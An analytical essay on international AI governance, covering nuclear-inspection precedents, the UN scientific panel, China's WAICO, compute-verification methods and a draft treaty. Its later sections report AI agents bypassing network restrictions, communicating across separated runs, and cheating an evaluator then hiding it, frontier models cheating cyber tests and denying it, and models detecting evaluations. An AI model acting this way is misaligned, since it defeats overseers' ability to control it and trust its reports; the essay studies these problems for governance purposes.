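The IAEA can inspect sites and report violations to its board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the board's 35 seats. The OPCW has stronger formal powers. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin 12 hours after notification, and the target cannot refuse. No member has requested one in nearly three decades, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

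An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspections then confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted limits in a 2015 deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and the agreement failed even though the agency had done its job.

Under New START, a joint American–Russian commission settled disputes by consensus, so it could not overrule Russia when Russia stopped inspections in 2022. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its members learned of a large Soviet weapons programme only from defectors.

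Wasil and colleagues conclude from these cases that an international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Their account of the IAEA also suggests a problem with enforcement. If an AI agency copied the nuclear system, it could report that the United States or China had broken the rules, but that country could veto any Security Council sanctions against it.

Two rivals can also inspect each other without an international organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, and inspections began that July, seven months after the signing. But the treaty had taken years to negotiate, and each side had missiles that the other could count.

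### The British institute and the network

Britain built its AI institute quickly because it didn't need any other country's agreement. The government announced a taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By mid-2024 the institute was testing some models before release. When it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its budget was about £66 million a year. It has since employed more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart started with about $10 million.

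The institute has money and staff but no right to see models, so a developer can still limit which version the institute tests and for how long. In AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security*, Britain and Germany also commit to work together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI.

The wider network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

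For their first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same exercises on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could change the results, a problem that a common evaluation framework would have to solve. Later tests covered AI agents and more languages.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network, which has no inspectors or treaty of its own. It can compare test methods now, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or a member to act on a bad test result.

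### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN took longer to set up its own scientific panel. Guterres created a panel on digital cooperation in 2018, Renata Dwan told Goldberg, and an advisory body on AI followed in 2023. All 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly established the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

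The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. The United States voted against their appointment. They serve in a personal capacity, and their job is to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and loss of human control, seven months into the term. Once it had members, the panel was about as quick as anyone could expect. The slow part was getting governments to agree on its terms and membership.

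The IPCC could rely on public temperature records and published research, but much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. Asianet Newsable reported that Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, but they are not obliged to. If a company finds dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model, the panel may learn of it months later or never.

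The Global Dialogue has an even lighter mandate, since it is only for discussion. According to Biometric Update, the General Assembly plans an informal meeting on 15 December 2026, between the Dialogue's annual sessions, to build political support for the next session. These meetings could eventually lead governments to open negotiations, but more meetings wouldn't make the Dialogue a regulator.

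### China's organisation in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation, WAICO, at a conference in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

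Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and others signed two weeks later, Fudan University reported. By November, 38 countries had signed and China had become the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, Vesti.ru reported.

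The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, compared with 18 for the IAEA (Magliveras 2026). Klerk.ru reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November. But it gave the same date for Russia's decree, and it is unclear whether a third country has ratified the agreement.

The low threshold lets WAICO start early with very few members. Its Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting. With three members, two could decide for an organisation that 38 countries had signed up to. Some of the rules may therefore be settled before the other signatories join.

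WAICO's tasks include sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research and training projects. It could start on these soon after it opens, because they don't require access to anyone's secret models. Under current plans, it would do little to check what frontier developers are doing, in China or anywhere else.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

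When the Call launched on 21 September 2026, a new institution became a stated aim of more than 20 leaders. Besides the mandatory testing, common standards and incident reports described earlier, they asked companies for transparent safety protocols and wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

The Call does not say who would make the testing mandatory. It also asks governments only to "explore" an institution to handle standards and verification and to convene states, and governments can explore an institution for years without founding one. They would also have to agree on which capability thresholds would trigger a meeting, and on who decides that a model has crossed one.

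Press counts of the countries behind the Call vary. The launch-day list from the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names:

- Nordic and Baltic countries: the leaders of Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia and Norway, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland.
- The rest of Europe: the leaders of Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, and the president of the European Commission.
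- Elsewhere: the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

That makes 20 countries and the Commission. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries. No Latin American leader was on the original list.

Hindustan Times noted that Britain and France were missing at launch, along with the United States and China. All four have a veto in the UN Security Council, and the British institute has more experience testing frontier models than almost any other government body. Britain and France have since backed the Paris Call, which does not create an institution.

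#### What has followed

Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched. The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

In November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres, who wants a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, asked member states there to begin discussing one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. A request to begin discussions comes before the mandate, the first of the seven treaty stages.

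Campaigners thought the Call was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, by threatening prison for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm and shut unsafe companies out of its market.

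National enforcement can start without a treaty, so governments that endorsed the Call could begin while the UN talks continue. But most of these countries have no leading AI developer, so the main threat they can make is to restrict sales, which would matter much more coming from the European Union than from Iceland or Moldova.

### Four designs and what each needs first

Governments exploring an institution have many proposals to choose from. Wasil and colleagues mention bodies to set standards, monitor compliance, detect unauthorised development or certify national regulators, as well as a joint project to develop advanced AI safely. Together with the scientific panel, these make four main designs.

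| Design | What it needs before it can work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts, a small secretariat and usable evidence | IPCC: first report within two years of its founding |
| Standards and certification body | Agreed tests and limits, regulators to apply them, and a cost for failing | Civil aviation: first standards in 1948, compulsory audits in 1999 |
| Inspectorate | A legal right of entry, something to measure, trained staff and protection for secrets | OPCW: first inspections 13 years after the mandate for full treaty negotiations |
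| Joint laboratory | Money, chips, researchers, a host country and agreement on who owns the results | CERN: first accelerator in 1957, three years after its convention took effect |

#### Standards and certification

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, so the next easiest institution to build is probably a standards body, but even that takes time. Governments agreed the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. The organization adopted its first technical standards in 1948 and began compulsory audits of every member's safety oversight only in 1999.

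Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version of this for AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose regulators met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Macron similarly argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for market access, dpa-AFX reported.

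The main attraction of such a scheme is that a group of large markets could start it without the United States and China. The members would then need to keep the standards up to date. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its control lists. AI tests can become outdated within months, so a certification body would need a faster way to revise them.

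#### Inspectors

An inspectorate depends on a treaty or similar agreement, and on methods that can show whether a developer is complying. Governments could save time by hiring and training inspectors while they wait for ratification. But at the median pace of past treaties, an international AI inspectorate would not be in place by 2031, even with a mandate in January 2028. Meeting that date would require a faster treaty than usual, or an agreement that members applied before ratifying it.

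An arrangement like the American–Soviet one could be quicker. The United States and China could each inspect using their own officials, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles in 1988, but they would still have to decide what those officials could see inside a data centre.

#### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model for joint research on AI. Its founding states had a working accelerator within a few years, but they were mostly friendly and had no companies competing to build a better one. The United States, China and Russia are all partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Leaders proposed it in 1985, the partners signed the agreement in 2006, and research operations are now due to start in 2034.

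A joint AI laboratory that built frontier models would need enough chips and researchers to keep up with companies, and its members would have to agree on who could use the models. Joint work on safety alone would be cheaper and could begin sooner, but its researchers would still need developers' permission to access advanced models.

### Is the atomic agency a good model?

Støre is the latest leader to compare an AI institution to the IAEA. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar body for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits above a certain level of capability or compute. A month later, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, replied that the nuclear model would not work for AI.

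The comparison with nuclear inspection works well for large AI training runs but poorly once a model exists. Critics usually object that uranium and plutonium are hard to produce and that inspectors can weigh them, seal them and measure their radiation, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto a drive. Defenders reply that training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, and that few companies can make the best chips. That reply gets weaker if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

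I find the other main objection harder to answer, because it concerns who gets inspected.

Full IAEA safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency that followed this pattern would inspect countries with no frontier developers closely and the United States and China only lightly, which would justify developing countries' suspicions about the word "safety".

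The IAEA rewards membership by helping countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and energy. Wasil and colleagues list such benefit-sharing among the lessons for AI. An AI agency could offer computing power, training and help with testing to countries that accepted its rules. It would compete with WAICO, which promises some of the same help without inspections. These benefits also wouldn't persuade the United States or China, which already have the technology.

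The IAEA's slow start also weakens the comparison, though less than it seems to. The agency had weak powers in its first decade, but it already had trained staff and working procedures when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a much bigger job. Governments could prepare for an AI treaty the same way by giving the existing network of AI safety institutes a permanent secretariat, shared test methods and staff used to handling companies' secrets. They could do most of that without the Security Council or a new treaty, but they would need to bring in China, which the network has so far left out.

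## When could states check that an AI agreement is being kept?

Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would need to tell what a data centre's chips are computing. A data centre training a new model can look just like one using an old model to answer customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods. For frontier AI, researchers published only a handful of papers on the problem from 2023 to 2025, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND.

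### Three promises to check

Suppose the United States and China promised to cap the size of training runs, test models for safety before every release, and not use frontier models for disinformation on a large scale.

The limit on training is hard to check because inspectors would have to prove that no one exceeded it. They would have to know about every large group of chips and account for how each was used.

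A promise to test models is easier to check, since a developer that kept it would want to prove it. Inspectors would need to confirm that the tests took place and that customers get the same model the testers examined. These checks would not show whether the tests are any good.

A ban on a particular use may be the hardest to check, because some harmful uses need few chips. Baker and colleagues cover only work that takes thousands of chips several months, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are especially hard to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect only limited verification of such rules even after five years of serious effort.

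For large-scale computing, Baker and colleagues break the job into four questions:

- Did the developer do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Are there any large data centres that nobody declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so even excellent records from known data centres would provide little assurance if nobody could rule out a secret one.

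### What each method could show

A chip register lists who owns each large group of AI chips and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to add because so few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make nearly all of them. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace, and China is building its own supply chain.

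Governments could practise verification on chip exports first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours as a relatively established way to confirm where chips are. In these tours, an auditor tells the data centre's staff where to point the camera. The US government could, for example, make such tours a condition of its export licences for advanced chips, which would not require a treaty.

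States can use satellites and electricity data to find large data centres without the owner's help. One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. Changes in power use can also suggest whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. But Baker and colleagues consider such readings alone too coarse to check compliance with detailed rules.

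On-site inspectors can count the chips and compare them with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an assessment that the strictest form of audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and constant monitoring, is not yet feasible.

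To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need records of the computing work. A developer would declare the code, data and results of each large job. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen pieces of the job on chips they trust and check whether the results roughly match. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole job.

That shows whether the declared work is genuine, but not whether the developer left anything out. To check for omissions, inspectors could use power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total work. If inspectors estimate 100 units of work and the developer declared 70, the developer has to explain the other 30. Devices attached to the network could also sample the data passing between chips. These estimates have margins of error, so inspectors might miss small violations.

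Mechanisms built into chips would give the clearest view. A chip could keep a signed record of which program it ran and on which data. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result. But these features would have to withstand attacks by the government being checked. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture.

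People who work on a secret AI project can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would require many people to stay quiet. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, let inspectors interview staff, and use their own intelligence agencies. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because a government might limit a secret project to a small, loyal group. They also become less reliable if AI takes over more of the engineering, since fewer people would know about the project.

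### Which methods are ready?

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds large groups of chips, and where | Possible now for new chips; harder for chips already sold |
| Satellites and power data | The location of large sites | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | That declared chips are present, or switched off | Usable now, with enough inspectors |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Signs of any kind of violation | Usable now, but reliability is unknown |
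| Repeated work, sensors and network devices | Whether declared work is genuine and complete | Needs research and large-scale installation |
| Records signed by chips | Exactly what each chip computed | Partly available, but not secure enough against a hostile state |

By the end of 2027, governments could use the first four methods to check large declared sites and look for hidden ones. But they would still struggle to show what a busy data centre was computing.

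Harack and colleagues, a team led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but thought they could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in January 2027, it would finish in January 2032, just after the medium term. Elsewhere they write of "a few years", which could mean 2030. They assumed difficult conditions, in which algorithms improve rapidly and training is spread across small data centres, so it might take less time if conditions are easier.

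The Oxford team is most hopeful about devices attached to data centres rather than built into chips. It thinks engineers could design, build and deploy these in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about them. They found plausible ways around every obstacle they identified, but the software to interpret the readings is still incomplete, and the strongest network devices would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. Several months is probably realistic for a simple device, but not for a system that two rival governments would trust.

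New mechanisms inside chips would take longer. A 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) saw no significant progress over the following year and used the same range in November 2025. They added one to two years to retrofit existing chips, or about four to produce new ones. On these estimates, the mechanisms would be in use between late 2028 and late 2032 with retrofitting, or between late 2031 and late 2034 with new chips.

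#### Money and pilots

Replacing chips that turn out to be insecure would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculated that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips of all types in 2023 alone. Adding devices to existing chips should be cheaper, but the most precise version could need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

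Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. The top of that range would buy about 330 H100s.

The British AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used confidential computing to test a model's safety without exposing private information. This is a promising way to check that tests took place, but everyone involved wanted the pilot to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how well the technology would work if a government tried to deceive the testers.

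### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty based on these methods in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, an American research organisation whose president, Nate Soares, co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would wipe out humanity. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

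The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Its main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion.

| What the draft treaty covers | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Ban on training new models | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP |
| Advance report, approval and monitoring | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Chips that must be in a declared, monitored facility | Any group with more computing power than 16 H100s |

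These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the main limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Scher and colleagues compare the limits with the Washington Naval Treaty, which made its members scrap warships they already had. They call their numbers best guesses. In August 2025, Scher presented an earlier draft that set the threshold at eight chips.

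Countries would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to gather their larger groups of chips into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it started. If inspectors couldn't be confident about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

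That last rule is the basis for the paper's claim that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today. Inspectors can tell whether a chip has power, even though they can't yet reliably tell what it is computing.

### How large a site must inspectors find?

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses, but chips do less than that in practice. At an assumed 400 trillion useful operations a second (4 × 10¹⁴) per chip, a thousand H100s would do 4 × 10¹⁷ a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

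| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably relatively easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Quite difficult at about this size and below |
| 16 | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume that the developer calculates with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, and gets more computation out of each chip.

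A site with 1,000 chips is the difficult case. The chips would cost about $30 million, which many companies could afford, and use about as much electricity as 1,000 homes. Such a site could break the treaty's main limit within a month, and it isn't clear that intelligence agencies could find it from outside. The treaty therefore relies on governments to trace smaller sites through sales records, mandatory reporting and police work, while foreign inspectors observe. This process would be hard to trust if the government itself were hiding the chips.

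A higher limit would make inspectors' work much easier. It would take 1,000 chips almost eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But that limit would also permit models trained with 100 times as much computing power as the MIRI researchers are willing to accept.

#### How better algorithms erode the limit

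A limit in FLOP restricts how much computing goes into a model, not what the model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, developers could get the ability that took 1,000 chips 29 days with far fewer chips in the same time:

- after one year, 333 chips;
- after two years, 111;
- after three years, 37;
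- after four years, 12.

After four years, the job would fit within the 16-chip allowance, which no inspector monitors. It would also need about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, only slightly more than the amount a developer must report.

Treaties are slow compared with this. Past treaties that entered into force took a median of 20 months to do so after adoption. If negotiators fixed a limit on training computing on the day they adopted the text, then by the time it became binding, a run within the limit could produce a model that would have needed about six times as much computing at adoption. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

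Under the MIRI draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency. For the change to last more than 30 days, the United States and China would both have to approve it. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient.

The research ban is much harder to verify than the limit on chips, partly because ideas don't need a power supply that satellites could find. Scher called the ban one of the weak points of the plan. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code and data used in permitted training for signs of banned methods, but it acknowledges that governments may struggle to define which improvements to data they want to ban.

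Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a particular level of AI ability indefinitely. They think verification should give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On that view, a limit that erodes over four years could still be worthwhile if governments used that time well.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector with enough access to prove that a developer is complying may also have enough to steal its work. The most valuable secrets are model weights and training methods, and the data centres being inspected may also handle military or intelligence work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a method suitable for road traffic data might be unacceptable for state secrets.

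Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. If China wanted to check an American company's training run, it would work roughly like this:

1. During training, equipment in the company's data centre makes a digital fingerprint of the code and data. Nobody can reconstruct the originals from the fingerprint, but any change to them would produce a different one.
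2. The company later sends the code and data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that they match the fingerprint.
4. The computers run China's tests. China can't see the company's data, and the company can't see the tests.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

This would solve most of the secrecy problem if both governments trusted the computers. That trust would be hard to establish, because examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it. The Oxford team says researchers still need to develop a realistic plan for a neutral data centre and test whether confidential computing can resist very sophisticated attacks.

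The MIRI draft is simpler and more intrusive. Officials would review training code and data under supervision and could not take copies away. Inspectors from both countries would have to check the methods used, so Chinese inspectors could learn something about how American companies train their models. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the risks of their plan.

Rivals have accepted similar risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and officials from the host country accompanied inspectors throughout their visits. Governments can make future inspections less sensitive before there is an agreement. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from advanced military equipment, which costs less if countries plan for it while building their data centres.

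### Is the bottleneck verification or political will?

States have limited their agreements to what they could check. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect. Better missile verification later made new agreements realistic, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Baker and colleagues expect AI agreements to depend on verification too, since neither rival wants to be the only one holding back.

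Scher and colleagues take the opposite view. They think governments could already check an agreement and mainly lack the political will. Two frightened governments could put inspectors in every large data centre and switch off chips whose work they couldn't check. That would be crude and very expensive, since it would also stop a lot of harmless work, and the governments would still need to find smaller sites.

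Both views are partly right, because research on verification reduces what states must give up to reach an agreement. In 2026, a strict limit on training would mean leaving chips idle and letting foreign inspectors read companies' code. With tested sensors and a neutral data centre, most chips could keep running and companies could keep most of their secrets. A government that refused the first deal might accept the second, even if it were no more worried about AI.

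In late 2026, the more immediate obstacle to a training limit is a lack of political will. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to accept one, and better sensors wouldn't change Trump's view that the United States has to win the AI race. Governments can also use verification problems as an excuse to reject an agreement. Better technology might have answered the American objections to biological weapons inspections in 2001, but nobody knows whether Washington would then have agreed to them.

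More modest agreements depend much less on verification. An incident channel needs none, because each side will notice if the other doesn't answer. Harack and colleagues found that sharing knowledge about AI risks is also feasible now, as long as the government providing it can accept the risk of misuse.

If governments fund the research only once they want a training limit, the five years of work will start only then. If an alarm at the end of 2028 prompted them to begin, they would have no reliable checks on busy data centres until the end of 2033. Until then, they could enforce a strict limit only by switching chips off.

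## How long will the safety research that agreements depend on take?

An agreement depends on safety research to prove that a developer's tests can detect a dangerous model, because even perfect monitoring of data centres would not prove this. Safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it.

Take a simple rule: no company may release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless its safeguards are good enough. Officials could write that sentence in an afternoon. To apply it, they would need four things from researchers:

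- a test that shows whether a model can give such help;
- a threshold for how much help is too much;
- evidence that the safeguards work, even when users try to get around them;
- a way to judge the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

An incident channel needs very little of this. The common evaluation framework in the Paris Call needs at least the first two, and a rule that holds models back needs all four.

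### What scientists concluded in 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025. It described an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Researchers still understood little about how models work internally. Safeguards had improved, but users could sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Testing had also become harder over the year, because more models could tell tests from real use or find loopholes in the tests.

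The same report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Seven months later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

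Part of the change comes from how loss of control was defined. In February it meant that nobody had a clear path to regaining control, while in September it meant that people could not reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The break-in doesn't meet the February definition, because OpenAI stopped it, but it arguably meets the September one.

The events were serious under either definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that, between May and July, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot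 every pattern, which is a scientific argument for sharing incident reports.

In its preliminary report in July, the panel warned that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" (quoted in The Citizen, *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*). It also found that existing safety tools often depend on the limited testing data that companies disclose (reported in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*).

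Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery. They wanted more attention to corporate liability, which has a long record in other industries. If they are right, governments can prevent many incidents without waiting for research. The panel agrees with them more than their article suggests, since it also named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But a regulator can't learn from stronger security around one model whether the next model will try to escape.

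### Can the tests detect danger?

Testing is the most developed of the four areas. Government institutes and companies already test AI models for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception, but the results are getting harder to interpret.

The British AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it tested broke the rules of its cybersecurity exercises. Few admitted it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). If a model cheats to find the answer, its score is weak evidence of its skill.

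Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. They might pick up on invented data, or on an obstacle that seems placed to provoke them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in December that this ability grows with each generation, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

In November, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found that all six models they studied did worse on a test of whether a model respects warnings than in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

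The models may have behaved this way because of what they thought the test was for. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because the warning then looked like a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases were only approximately matched and that six models is a small sample.

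This makes a common standard harder to write, because no fixed correction works when the gaps vary this much between models from one company. If every model scored 20 points too low, regulators could add 20 to each score.

The format of a test also affects the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format, for example whether a model chose from a list of answers or wrote its own. If two countries followed the same rule requiring a score of 90% but used different formats, the same model could score 93% in one country and 80% in the other.

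Some tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level.

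Longer tasks take a lot of work to make, because people have to do them first. Suppose METR wanted 50 tasks that each take an expert 160 hours, or four working weeks, and had three experts attempt each one. The experts would spend 24,000 hours, about 12 years of work for one person. METR could hire more people, but a newer model might pass the ceiling before the work was finished.

### Who decides how much danger is too much?

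Companies already classify their models by danger. OpenAI judged that its GPT-6.2 Astra model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model was Critical for biology but was not confident about it. Outsiders can read the same results and remain unsure whether a model meets a threshold.

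Research can improve such judgements but cannot settle all of them. In a hypothetical trial, 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with an internet search, and 15% complete it with a model's help. A bigger trial would make those figures more precise, but governments would still have to decide whether ten more successes per hundred novices is tolerable. That decision is harder if the same model also helps laboratories develop vaccines. Ministers failed to agree on shared thresholds after the Seoul summit, and better science would have solved only part of their problem.

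Thresholds based on training compute avoid this argument, but better algorithms erode them.

### Do the safeguards work?

Companies rarely say in advance what would prove that a safeguard is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on this point. OpenAI listed ways it might check its safeguards, such as having experts attack them, but did not commit to any and left the decision to an internal advisory group.

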